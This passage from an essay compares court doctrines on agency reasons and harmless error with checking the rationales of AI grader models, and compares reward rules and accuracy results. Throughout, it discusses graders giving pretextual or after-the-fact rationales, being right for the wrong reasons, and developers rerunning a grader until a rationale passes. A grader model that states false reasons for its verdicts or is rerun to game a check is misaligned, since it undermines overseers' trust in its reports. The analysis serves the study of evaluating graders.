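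Calcutt mentions a narrow exception for cases in which the law required the agency to do what it did. In those cases, a wrong explanation is no reason to overturn the decision, because the agency had no choice.

### Which kind of question does a grader answer?

Some of a grader's questions resemble Gowran's tax bill. In one rationale from the speed-of-light example, the grader chose the right response but accepted the other response's wrong answer as correct. Anyone who does the division can still confirm the verdict without asking the grader to decide again.

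The two travel plans are closer to Chenery, because the user hadn't said whether the budget or the stops mattered more. Suppose a grader picks the cheaper plan on the mistaken ground that the other plan leaves out a museum. A checker could defend that choice by pointing out that many travellers would care most about saving money. But the checker would then be making its own judgment rather than confirming the grader's, and the grader might have picked the other plan without that mistake.

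Many verdicts combine the two, as the banker's penalty did. Suppose a grader finds three factual errors in an essay and gives it 5 out of 10, but the essay contains only one error. A checker can correct the count, but whether 5 is still the right mark depends on how many points a grader should deduct for one error. If the instructions deduct one point per error, the checker can calculate the right mark, but if they leave the deduction to the grader, somebody has to mark the essay again.

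The developer's instructions therefore determine how much of the verdict a reviewer can repair. A detailed rubric with fixed weights gives definite answers to questions that would otherwise require judgment. A reviewer can then check whether a verdict follows from the weights, even if the weights themselves are bad.

The law is moving some questions from one group to the other. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Choosing between reasonable readings was partly a matter of policy, so it made sense to hold an agency to its reasons. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now find the single best meaning of a statute themselves, so the agency's explanation looks much less important.

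The federal appeals court in Washington raised this possibility on July 28, 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had changed the first step of its test for whether alterations to a large source of air pollution need a permit, so that it counted a project's pollution reductions as well as its increases. Environmental groups argued that the EPA had relied on its freedom under *Chevron* to interpret an unclear statute, and that the court therefore couldn't uphold the rule on the different ground that the EPA's interpretation was the best one.

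Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that there is reason to think Chenery no longer applies to purely legal questions, but she did not need to decide the point. The EPA had also said at the time that its reading was the best one, and the court was satisfied that this reason alone would have led to the same rule.

Trial judges have reacted differently, according to *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group. One judge noted that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but said that courts must still consider whether an agency has anything left to decide once the court has interpreted the statute. Another held that Chenery does not limit the arguments a court may consider about a statute's meaning. The question is open, but the disagreement involves the same principle as Chenery and Gowran, that a court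 gains little by asking an agency to answer a legal question that has one right answer if the court already knows it.

### Justified, or only justifiable?

Canada's Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for children of people who represent or work for a foreign government. But the official's reasons did not address strong evidence that the exception covers only children whose parents have diplomatic immunity.

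The Court found the decision unreasonable. It explained that where the law requires reasons, those reasons must justify the decision, and it is not enough that someone could justify the outcome. A judge may read the reasons in light of the file and should not expect perfection, but normally may not replace a flawed basis for the decision with a better one. Earlier Canadian cases had encouraged judges to consider reasons an official could have given, as well as those the official gave.

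This gives a name to the gap that Lai and colleagues measured. Accuracy counts the verdicts that are at least justifiable, meaning that people chose the same response and could say why, while the fidelity score is meant to count the verdicts that are justified.

Vavilov also shows that the American distinction is not the only possible one. The official misread a statute, and after Loper Bright an American court would probably decide for itself what the statute means. The Canadian Court usually lets the official answer such questions first, so it examines the official's reasoning even on points of law. It also expects fuller reasons when a decision has severe consequences for someone. A developer could likewise expect more of a grader's rationale when the verdict decides whether a student passes than when it adds one point to a benchmark score.

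### Wrong, inadequate, late and false reasons

Courts object to stated reasons on several different grounds, and each corresponds to something that can go wrong with a grader's rationale.

| What is wrong | Example from the cases | Closest property of a rationale | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason is mistaken | The SEC misread the existing law | Soundness | Check the claims |
| The reason is inadequate | No explanation for giving up airbags | Support | Check whether the reasons justify the choice |
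| The reason is late | Lawyers explained the choice of remedy in court | None by itself, but it puts faithfulness in doubt | Find out when the reason first appeared, and from whom |
| The reason is a pretext | The census question, discussed below | Faithfulness | Investigate how the decision was really made |

The match between mistaken reasons and soundness is only approximate. The SEC described the managers' conduct accurately but applied a rule that didn't exist. A grader can likewise describe two advertisements correctly but reject one for breaking a limit the user never set. Checking its claims about the advertisements would not reveal the error, which is in the standard it applied.

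Inadequate reasons in court are much like a grader's reasons that don't support its verdict. Even if everything the highway agency said against automatic seat belts was right, it did not justify abandoning airbags, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under Sun and colleagues' strict test, a grader's rationale that leaves out a criterion likewise fails to justify the verdict. Courts are usually less strict. In Chenery the Court said it required only grounds that could sustain the decision, not reasons in a particular form or "artistic refinement".

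Late reasons are harder to classify because they may be both good and true. At a panel described in the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999), the law professor Ron Levin suggested that courts could let an agency's lawyers argue that a reason had been part of the agency's thinking all along, even if it had been badly expressed. Chris Wright, then the chief lawyer of the Federal Communications Commission, added that a new reason is often a response to a new objection, since challengers may hire better lawyers for the appeal who raise arguments that nobody had put to the agency.

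The same is true of graders. If a user challenges a verdict by pointing to an overlooked strength in the losing answer, the grader has to say something new. But a language model can write a plausible defence of almost any verdict, including one it did not reach, so the new explanation is weak evidence about the old decision. It is safer to have the grader compare the answers again, taking the objection into account, and to treat the result as a new verdict. This resembles the new decision the department could have made in Regents.

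A reason given after the decision is more doubtful when someone other than the decider wrote it, as is often the case. The lawyers in Burlington had not chosen the remedy they were defending. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons to fit choices that people had made. Under the Chenery rule, a court would not accept such reasons as the basis for those people's decisions, however convincing they were.

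Pretext is the most serious fault, and ordinary checks of the reasoning may miss it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The official reason was that the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. As Eidelson recounts, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted this reason as adequate in substance but ruled against the Secretary because it was not the real one. The evidence showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from early on and his staff had then looked for another department to request it.

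A checker that examined only whether the stated reasons were sound and supported the decision might have passed the Secretary's explanation. It might also pass a grader that chose an answer for the date on its label and then praised the answer's accuracy. American courts rarely find pretext, partly because they normally judge an agency on its official record and avoid asking what its leaders were thinking. The census case was unusual because the challengers obtained internal documents and other evidence outside that record.

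Eidelson identifies one more kind of bad explanation, "buck-passing", in which an official presents a free choice as a legal requirement. Eidelson's example is Regents. A grader does something similar when it says that the rubric favours the cheaper travel plan, although the rubric doesn't rank cost against completeness. This hides the grader's choice, so nobody asks whether it was right.

### Why refuse a better reason?

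Chenery gives two arguments for its rule. First, a court that upholds an agency's decision for reasons the agency didn't give is making a choice that Congress gave to the agency, just as it would be if it overturned a decision it disliked. Second, a court can't review a decision properly unless it knows what the decision was based on.

Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, finds a deeper basis for the Chenery rule in the Constitution. The US Congress may delegate power to agencies only within limits. Most courts and scholars take this to mean that the statute must contain some guiding standard. Stack argues that the agency must also state its grounds for using the power, a limit he says has been neglected. Chenery enforces this limit by making the decision's validity depend on the stated grounds. This ensures that officials who answer to the public accepted those grounds,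 and that a lawyer did not invent them later. It also makes agencies more consistent and rational by getting them into the habit of explaining themselves.

Eidelson puts more emphasis on politics. On Eidelson's account, the Supreme Court used the demand for reasons in the Regents and census cases to make an administration politically accountable for its choices. Voters may blame the law if officials say it forced them to end a popular programme, but they can judge the officials if the stated reason is that the programme was bad policy. Officials avoid much of that judgment if they offer the policy defence only in court, after the public argument has moved on. Eidelson accepts that some objections to this use of the courts are serious, and presents it as new, since courts traditionally reviewed agencies for mistakes and illegality and left politics to the voters.

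Other defences of the rule are more practical. Levin pointed out that once an agency has adopted a policy, it has an incentive to offer any argument that might save it, so its later reasoning is less balanced than its reasoning beforehand. Judge Laurence Silberman of the Washington appeal court described how easily a judge's own views could become the agency's position. A friendly judge asks whether the agency means to argue a certain point, and the agency's lawyer sees a chance to win and says yes. Silberman also thought the rule encourages agencies to examine a policy closely before anyone sues.

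*Chenery Unmasked*, a law review article, argues that the rule is too rigid. It accepts that courts should often reject late reasons, but says that relying on them is sometimes sensible and that courts already do so by quietly bending the rule. This makes the law harder to understand than if courts admitted what they were doing. The article disagrees with Stack that the constitution requires the rule. It says judges created the rule to make agencies responsible and review efficient, and could replace it with a more flexible approach. It quotes Judge Henry Friendly, who called the application of Chenery "perhaps more art than science".

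The other main complaint is cost. As the Federalist Society panel discussed, an agency whose case is sent back may copy its lawyers' argument into a new decision and reach the same result, after more expense for everyone. Chenery's history is a fair example. Silberman considered these costs small, and the panel agreed that there was too little evidence about what agencies do after such rulings. The reply, based on State Farm, is that some agencies do change their minds, and a court that supplied the missing reason would never learn which.

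Both sides think that some flaws in an explanation should not undo a decision. Under the doctrine of harmless error, courts let a decision stand despite mistakes that made no difference, and much of the dispute about Chenery is over how broadly they should apply that doctrine.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Congress gave the FDIC the authority to choose the penalty, so a court that chooses it instead usurps that authority. A grader has no comparable authority. A developer can overrule its verdicts, rewrite its criteria or replace it, so a checker that supplies a better reason doesn't usurp any authority. Chenery's argument about protecting the decision-maker's authority therefore doesn't apply to graders, and neither does Stack's argument about the limits on delegation.

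When a checker repairs a rationale for an open-ended comparison, though, the result is the checker's judgment under the grader's name. A developer may have tested the grader for bias but not the checker, and could believe the grader is making choices that the checker is in fact making. Silberman's friendly judge causes the same confusion about who made the decision.

Graders aren't accountable to voters either. Requiring a grader to give its real reasons can't expose it to criticism or make it lose an election, so most of Eidelson's argument doesn't apply to them. Accountability still matters for the people who use the grader. If a public university fails a student on a grader's verdict, the university made the decision and owes the student an explanation. It can't give an honest one if it doesn't know why the grader gave that mark.

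The most practical difference is that a grader can usually reconsider in seconds or minutes. The SEC took two years to reaffirm its order, and the managers waited another two for the final ruling. A grader's speed weakens both the complaint that sending a decision back is wasteful and Gowran's reason for not doing so. Being able to repeat decisions also makes pretext much easier to investigate. Researchers can swap the labels on two answers and count how many verdicts change, whereas nobody could have asked the Secretary of Commerce to keep remaking the census decision with one fact changed.

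Making a grader easy to rerun is also risky, because a developer could run it until it produced a rationale that passed the check. That would be like letting an agency's lawyers write a hundred briefs and file only the best one. The chosen rationale might be sound and well supported but provide very little evidence of why the grader usually reaches that verdict.

Courts also don't start with the right answer, but developers who train graders on labelled pairs do. This seems to make training a clear case for Gowran's rule. The annotators have already made the judgment, the grader's task is to predict it, and a prediction that matches is correct whatever its reasons. On this view, even a choice between two advertisements has a right answer, because the people entitled to choose have already chosen.

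But upholding a judgment and rewarding a grader have different effects. The Supreme Court accepted that Gowran owed the tax but rejected the Board's theory that the dividend itself was taxable. Outcome-only training can't accept a verdict while rejecting its reasons, because its single reward for a correct verdict also reinforces any bad reasons that came with it.

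## When do courts let a decision stand despite a faulty reason?

Under the doctrine of harmless error, courts let a decision stand if the faulty reason did not affect the outcome. They disagree about how certain they must be of this and which side must prove it. A developer who finds a false claim in a grader's rationale faces the same two questions. These questions will come up often, because most rationales make several claims, and one can be false even if the rest are true.

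In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts reviewing agency decisions to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error". An error is prejudicial if it harmed the party complaining about it. Chenery, decided three years earlier, favors setting aside a decision that an agency justified with a bad reason, even if the agency would probably have made the same decision anyway. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court called this conflict a "vexing problem" and left most of it unresolved.

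### When sending a decision back would be pointless

Courts most readily let a decision stand when the agency would certainly make it again. The U.S. Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969) concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which runs elections in which workers choose a union. The Board had ordered a company to hand over its employees' names and addresses so that two unions could contact them before a vote. The company refused, both unions lost, and the Board ordered a new election and demanded the list again. It relied on a general rule from one of its earlier cases. Four justices thought that rule invalid because the Board had made it without the required public notice and comment.

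The four justices upheld the order anyway, because the Board could have demanded the list from this company without any general rule. They had no doubt that it would. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that sending the case back would be "an idle and useless formality".

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought Chenery required exactly that. The company had objected to handing over the list, and the Board's regional office had refused to consider its objections because it believed the rule was binding. Harlan also warned that agencies could ignore rulemaking procedures if courts enforced the results anyway. Justice Hugo Black made a similar complaint, but he and two others voted to uphold the order because they thought the rule was valid.

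Fortas was probably right about what the Board would do, but Harlan and Black worried about what agencies would learn from the ruling. Their worry applies especially to a grader in training, which learns from whatever its developers reward.

The Court later read Wyman-Gordon narrowly. According to *Chenery in the Trenches*, a post on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, the Court said in Calcutt that courts need not send a case back when there is not "the slightest uncertainty" about the result. Calcutt, the case about the banker's penalties, didn't meet that standard.

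### Who has to show that the error mattered?

Courts are rarely that certain, so one side has to lose when there is doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) concerned veterans who had claimed disability benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must tell claimants what information they need to provide, and its notices had been deficient. The VA had refused benefits to one of the veterans, Sanders, because it found that the blindness in his right eye was unrelated to his military service.

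An appeals court had presumed that any such deficiency harmed the claimant unless the VA showed that the claimant already knew the missing information or that the law ruled out benefits anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach as too rigid. It said that judges should look at the facts of each case and that the party attacking a decision normally has to show that the error caused harm. It also thought it unreasonable to expect the VA to prove what a claimant had known or that no helpful evidence existed. Three justices would have left the burden on the government, Courthouse News reported.

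The Court's practical argument was that the VA would struggle to find this evidence, while a veteran usually knows what he would have sent. With a grader, the same argument favours the person who challenges the verdict. A student who finds a false criticism in the explanation of their mark can't rerun the university's grader to see whether the criticism affected the mark, but the university can.

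In Chapman v. California (1967), the Supreme Court held that when an error at trial violates a defendant's constitutional rights, a court can let the conviction stand only if the state proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The prosecutor in that case had urged the jury to treat the defendants' silence at trial as a sign of guilt, and the Court overturned the convictions.

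Read literally, "contribute" makes this test stricter in a second way. If a grader prefers a response for four reasons, each may contribute to the verdict even if any three would have been enough. So showing that the verdict would have been the same without one reason doesn't show that the reason contributed nothing.

Courts in England and Wales let decisions stand more readily. Under section 31(2A) of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been "substantially different" without the official's mistake. The judge doesn't have to be certain of this, and the test can be met even if the outcome might have been slightly different. Suppose a grader took off 2 marks out of 100 because of a false criticism, and the student failed by 15. The fail would stand under this test, even though the mark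 was wrong.

Such a test requires judges to predict what an official would have done, and they can get this wrong. Jackson's *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* describes Hippolyte, a 2025 immigration case in which the Court of Appeal reversed a judge who had refused a remedy on this ground, the first time an appeal court had done so.

### Where harmless error meets Chenery

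In White Lion, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let several companies sell dessert-, candy- and fruit-flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. It had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping young people from taking up the products would be "critical", but then decided not to read those plans, "for the sake of efficiency". In the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless. It had since read other companies' plans, which it said were essentially the same, and had rejected their applications too.

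The appeals court had held that an agency's error is harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court called this too strict. It said courts have long accepted that they need not send a case back when only one of the many factual findings supporting a decision is unsound.

However, the Court thought the FDA's position might be too lenient. If an error were harmless whenever the agency would have reached the same result, the exception could override the Chenery rule. The Court approved Judge Henry Friendly's formula that a court should generally send back a decision that rests on a faulty reason, even if there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result "by another course of reasoning". The Court also noted that the FDA had found no earlier case in which the Court had excused a legal mistake because a later decision came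 out the same way. It then returned the case to the appeals court without choosing a standard.

Earlier cases had given the Court little guidance. Notice & Comment notes that Sanders never cited Chenery and that Calcutt never mentioned the rule of prejudicial error. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) objects that the lower court received little additional guidance.

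Appeals courts have since had no clear standard. In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Oldham (2026) reversed a lower court that had sided with the department. The department had wrongly told a doctor that he was not eligible to have a report about him reconsidered. In court, it said it had examined his new evidence and found it insufficient. Oldham refused to consider that explanation and did not ask whether the doctor would have lost anyway.

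Eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit upheld an Army board's decision in *Dudt v. Driscoll* (2026) even though the board's reasoning "could have been clearer", because any error was harmless. According to Mealey's *5th Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For FDA* (2026), Oldham's own court excused a different kind of error in the autumn, finding that any failure by the FDA to seek public comment before removing two weight-loss drugs from its shortage list was harmless.

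These cases are easier to reconcile if we look at what remains without the mistake. The department had given the doctor only one reason, so once that proved false, nothing it had told him supported its decision. The FDA's findings about the supply of the two drugs didn't depend on whether it had invited comments.

### Would this grader have agreed, or any reasonable grader?

A court may call an error harmless for either of two reasons. The first is that the same decider would have reached the same result without the error, as the FDA argued by pointing to its later refusals. The second is that any reasonable decider would have reached that result. The exception for decisions that the law required rests on the second reason, since it doesn't matter who decides if only one decision is lawful.

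The answers can differ. The agency in Calcutt might well have imposed the same ban on the banker for a much smaller loss, but another reasonable regulator might have settled for a fine. Conversely, in the speed-of-light example, any competent grader should prefer the response with the correct travel time, but an erratic one might switch to the other response once its false reason about style is removed.

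Each question suggests a test for a grader's verdict, and both tests start by removing the false reason. A developer can then run the grader again several times to find out what this grader would have done. A checker can find out what any reasonable grader would have done by asking whether the remaining reasons are still enough to support the verdict.

The second test fits well with Chenery because it only removes reasons and doesn't rest the verdict on grounds the grader didn't give. It also resembles the exception the Court accepted in White Lion for a decision with many findings and one mistake. But a rerun can reach the old verdict for entirely new reasons, which is the situation Friendly warned about, so a developer should check whether the reasons in the new rationales also appeared in the original.

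### Striking a reason and checking what remains

The coding comparison used earlier to explain Sun and colleagues' method illustrates the second test. A led B by at least 0.5 on correctness, instructions and completeness and tied with it on clarity, so A's guaranteed margin was 0.425.

Suppose a checker then finds that the claims about one criterion are false. The formula treats a criterion with no verified comparison as a possible total loss, so striking criterion k takes away the lead it guaranteed, L_k, and also counts its full weight, w_k, against A:

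new margin = old margin − w_k × (1 + L_k)

If the struck criterion is completeness, this gives 0.425 − 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.125. A still wins in the worst case, so the error is harmless. If the struck criterion is correctness, it gives 0.425 − 0.40 × 1.5 = −0.175. B might now be the better answer, so the error is not harmless. The last column of the table shows the result under a more lenient rule, which treats the struck criterion as a tie.

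| Criterion struck | Weight | Guaranteed margin | Margin if treated as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.425 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Instructions | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| Correctness | 0.40 | −0.175 | 0.225 |

Three of these four verdicts survive if any positive guaranteed margin is enough. Only two survive if the developer wants a margin of at least 0.1 to allow for mistakes by the checker. If struck criteria count as ties, all four survive, including the one that has lost its most important reason.

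The burden of proof can likewise change the outcome on the same evidence. After the checker strikes correctness, A's weighted lead could be anywhere from −0.175 to 0.85, so A might lose or might win easily. Neither side can then prove who wins, so the verdict falls if the developer has to show that A still wins, and stands if a challenger has to show that B wins.

A standard of probability falls between these extremes, but it requires an assumption about the missing criterion. If every possible lead on correctness is equally likely and A's other leads are as small as the claims allow, A would win about 78% of the time. That is enough if the verdict only has to be more likely right than wrong, but it is far from proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Treating every lead as equally likely may overstate A's chances, because if the grader said that B's code crashes and the checker finds that it runs,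 B probably did well on correctness.

Mistakes that are harmless individually can also change the verdict when combined. The verdict survives if the checker strikes either instructions or completeness, but if it strikes both, the margin drops to −0.25. A checker should therefore remove all the false claims at once, along with any conclusions that depend on them. If it tests each one separately, it could excuse a rationale in which nearly everything is wrong.

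Whether an error is harmless also depends on the weights. For general questions, Sun and colleagues give correctness and instructions 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. The same findings still produce a margin of 0.425, but removing the instructions criterion now leaves −0.025 instead of 0.05. The same false claim is therefore harmless for a coding question but harmful for a general one. Developers should set the weights before they see which verdicts would survive, or they could choose weights that preserve the verdicts they prefer.

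In practice, the test may also be less sensitive than the formula suggests. In Sun and colleagues' tests with planted flaws, the score for decision support missed more than half of the cases in which they had removed supporting reasons. Removing a reason that the checker had verified as a clear win for the chosen answer should have lowered the score by at least 0.10, even for the criterion with the smallest weight, and a fall of 0.05 counted as detection. Perhaps the checker had never verified many of the removed reasons, so they had not counted toward the score in the first place. A checker that wrongly rejects good reasons would make harmless errors look harmful, because it would leave too little to support the verdict.

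### Striking a reason and running the grader again

A rerun doesn't need weights or a formula, but it is hard to keep the false reason out. A grader that sees the same answers may make the same mistake again. Telling it that the claim is false could change the verdict merely because graders often back down when challenged, as the experiment with appeals to authority showed. It is safer to have the grader write many new rationales and count only those that don't repeat the false claim.

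The number of runs a developer needs depends on the standard. If the grader picks A in five runs out of five, the developer can be 95% confident that it would pick A more than half the time. To be equally confident of a rate above 90%, the developer needs 29 identical verdicts in a row, and for a rate above 95%, 59. Courts don't attach percentages to their tests, but a developer who wants something like "highly likely" will need dozens of runs for each disputed verdict. The runs must also include some randomness. Sun and colleagues set their Llama grader to always pick the most probable next word, so repeated runs on the same prompt would give essentially the same rationale every time.

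The burden of proof matters a lot when a grader's results are mixed. Suppose the grader picks A in seven runs out of ten. A grader that tossed a coin would pick A at least seven times in about 17% of ten-run trials, so the developer hasn't shown that this grader favours A. A challenger who had to show that it favours B would have an even weaker case. So the verdict stands only if the challenger bears the burden.

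Even if every run gives the same verdict, that is weak evidence when the stated reasons didn't produce the verdict. If a grader always picks the first answer, and a developer strikes a false reason and runs it 59 times with A in first place, it will pick A 59 times. The test will correctly show that the false reason made no difference, but the true reasons made no difference either. The developer might then keep the verdict, believing that the true reasons were enough to produce it.

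The FDA's later refusals had a related weakness, because an agency that has already rejected many similar applications has a motive to reject the next ones, if only to be consistent. A fresh run of a grader has no earlier decision to stay consistent with, but it repeats the grader's biases, and repetition can make a bias look like a firm judgment.

Swapping the order of the answers in half the runs would expose the grader that always picks the first one. Milder forms of this bias are common. Before training, the Llama and Qwen graders in Sun and colleagues' study chose the same answer in both orders for only 61.2% and 67.9% of pairs. Training on better rationales raised this to 74.2% and 81.4%, so even the better grader still changed its choice in nearly one pair in five.

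Swapping the order won't expose a preference for length or a confident tone, because those stay with the answer when it moves. To detect such preferences, a developer can edit the answers so that the grader's true reasons become false, as the clinical-trial researchers did with patients' records. If the grader still picks A after an edit that leaves B as the only program that works, it would probably have picked A no matter which of its reasons, true or false, was removed.

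## Does rewarding good reasons produce better graders?

Graders rewarded for their reasons as well as their verdicts usually pick the preferred answer more often than graders trained on verdicts alone. In four studies that compared the two, accuracy gains ranged from almost nothing to nine percentage points. The reasons mostly improved more than the verdicts, and models trained with these graders usually improved too. But each team used a different reward rule, so the results don't settle whether a correct verdict with bad reasons should earn no reward or just a smaller one.

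### Four reward rules

Let V be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be a score for the rationale between 0 and 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two:

reward = V × Q

Their Q gives the grader more reward when the reasons that match human ones come earlier in its list. Each matching reason is scored by the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and Q is the sum of these scores divided by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the first and third of the grader's three reasons match. Q is then (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the second and third match instead, Q is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.29.

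Lai and colleagues use a strict gate:

reward = 1 if V = 1 and the rationale passes, otherwise 0

Wang, Wang and colleagues pay for every correct verdict and add a bonus:

reward = V × (1 + λP)

P is 1 if the rationale's match with the human critique scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A judgment in an invalid format earns −1.

Sun and colleagues use their score for ranking:

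score = (V + λQ) / (1 + λ), with λ = 0.5

Under this rule, the worst correct judgment scores 0.67 and the best incorrect one 0.33, so a wrong verdict never outscores a right one, however good its reasons. The team collects eight judgments of each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. It first trains the grader to imitate the highest-scoring judgments. It then trains the grader on pairs of high- and low-scoring judgments using direct preference optimization, which makes the grader more likely to write the high-scoring judgment than the low-scoring one.

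The next table applies the rules to four judgments of the same pair of answers. The pass mark is 0.5, and λ is 0.5 in the two rules that use it. The teams measure Q differently, so the example compares only the rules.

| Judgment | Outcome-only | Multiply | Both must pass | Bonus | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Q = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| Correct, Q = 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
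| Wrong, Q = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, Q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second judgment is probably a lucky guess. Only the strict gate scores it the same as a wrong verdict. Multiplication scores it almost as low, while the bonus and the ranking keep it well above any wrong verdict.

However, the raw reward isn't what changes the grader. Both Wang teams train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes a judgment more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If all three reinforcement-learning rules were used this way, the four judgments would get these results:

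| Judgment | Outcome-only | Multiply | Both must pass | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Q = 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| Correct, Q = 0.2 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, Q = 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.74 | −0.58 | −0.96 |
| Wrong, Q = 0 | −1.00 | −0.74 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

Training on outcomes alone reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the well-reasoned judgment. Training with the bonus reinforces the guess less than half as much, and training with multiplication mildly discourages it.

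But if the grader never produces the good judgment, the group contains only the other three. Multiplication then gives the lucky guess 1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies its small lead over the other two. A correct judgment with perfect reasons would get the same 1.41 if it replaced the lucky guess. The strict gate gives all three a reward of 0, so the grader learns nothing from the pair. Multiplication therefore works as a gate only when the group contains a judgment better than a lucky guess.

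When every verdict in a group is correct, the grader learns nothing from outcome-only training, because all the rewards are equal. Chen and colleagues cite this as an argument for multiplying, which still gives different rewards when the quality of the reasons differs. The problem was smaller than usual in their experiment, at least at first, because they chose pairs that the grader had judged correctly in only two to six of eight attempts.

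The ranking rule also lets the grader learn from groups in which every verdict is correct, if the best and worst rationales differ enough. When a group contains wrong verdicts, Sun and colleagues pair only the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments. The lucky guess in the example is neither, so this stage doesn't use it.

Scoring the reasons adds nothing if every rationale gets about the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for models that write plans for another model to carry out, and the same algebra applies to graders. If Q is 0.8 for every rationale, multiplying by Q gives correct verdicts a reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0, which GRPO normalizes to the same values as 1 and 0. A checker that approves nearly everything therefore reduces any of these reward rules to outcome-only training.

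### How much more accurate did the graders become?

Each team also trained a grader on verdicts alone for comparison. The table shows the percentage of pairs each grader judged correctly.

| Rule and starting model | Test | Outcome-only | Reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Multiply, Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Multiply, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
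| Multiply, Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Both must pass, Qwen3-8B | Average of three | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Both must pass, Qwen3-14B | Average of three | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Bonus, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of seven | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Rank, Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Rank, Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Rank, Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |
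| Rank, Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues report the largest gains. They trained both graders the same way and changed only the reward. Qwen3-14B's average score on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose from 76.8% to 82.9%. RM-Bench contains pairs that differ in subtle errors and in style, while JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both base their labels on which answer is correct. This makes the result more persuasive, because the grader learned from human reasons for one set of preferences and then did better on questions whose answers don't depend on those reasons.

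JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, though. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about six points. The nine-point gain for Qwen3-14B is therefore probably real, while the six-point gain for the larger model is less certain. Gains in single subjects are even less certain. For example, the larger model's score on code rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, a difference of only eight pairs out of 42.

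The gain from the bonus is smaller than reported. Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.648 with the bonus and 0.616 without it, but the seven scores they list for the grader with the bonus average 0.634. The other averages in that comparison match their scores, so 0.648 looks like a mistake, and the real gain is just under two points instead of more than three. The grader still scored higher with the bonus on all seven tests.

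The strict gate hardly changed accuracy. Most of the larger model's improvement came from RewardBench 2, where its score rose from 88.1% to 92.0%. On PPE-Preference, it scored 65.7% under either reward. The gate had a much larger effect on the reasons. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 29.2% for the gated 14B grader and 46.9% for the outcome-only one.

The ranking rule's result depends on how Sun and colleagues combine their three scores for soundness, coverage and decision support. The outcome-only Llama grader scored 46.7% on RM-Bench when verdicts had to be correct in both orders of the answers. Ranking by the usual cube root of the three scores' product raised this to 52.9%, but ranking by their ordinary average gave 43.0%, which is worse than ignoring the reasons. A developer who measures reasons badly may therefore get a better grader by not rewarding them.

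The outcome-only version probably also had less training data. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs of judgments that Sun and colleagues used came from groups where every verdict was correct, and training on verdicts alone can't use such pairs. Adding 3,000 pairs in random order to the outcome-only version's data would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking and how much from further training.

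A similar doubt applies to the teams that use reference reasons. Those reasons include what was wrong with an answer, which the label alone doesn't. Any improvement in the grader might therefore come from the human explanations rather than from withholding credit for lucky verdicts. The bonus improved accuracy without withholding any credit for correct verdicts.

### Should a wrong verdict earn credit for its reasons?

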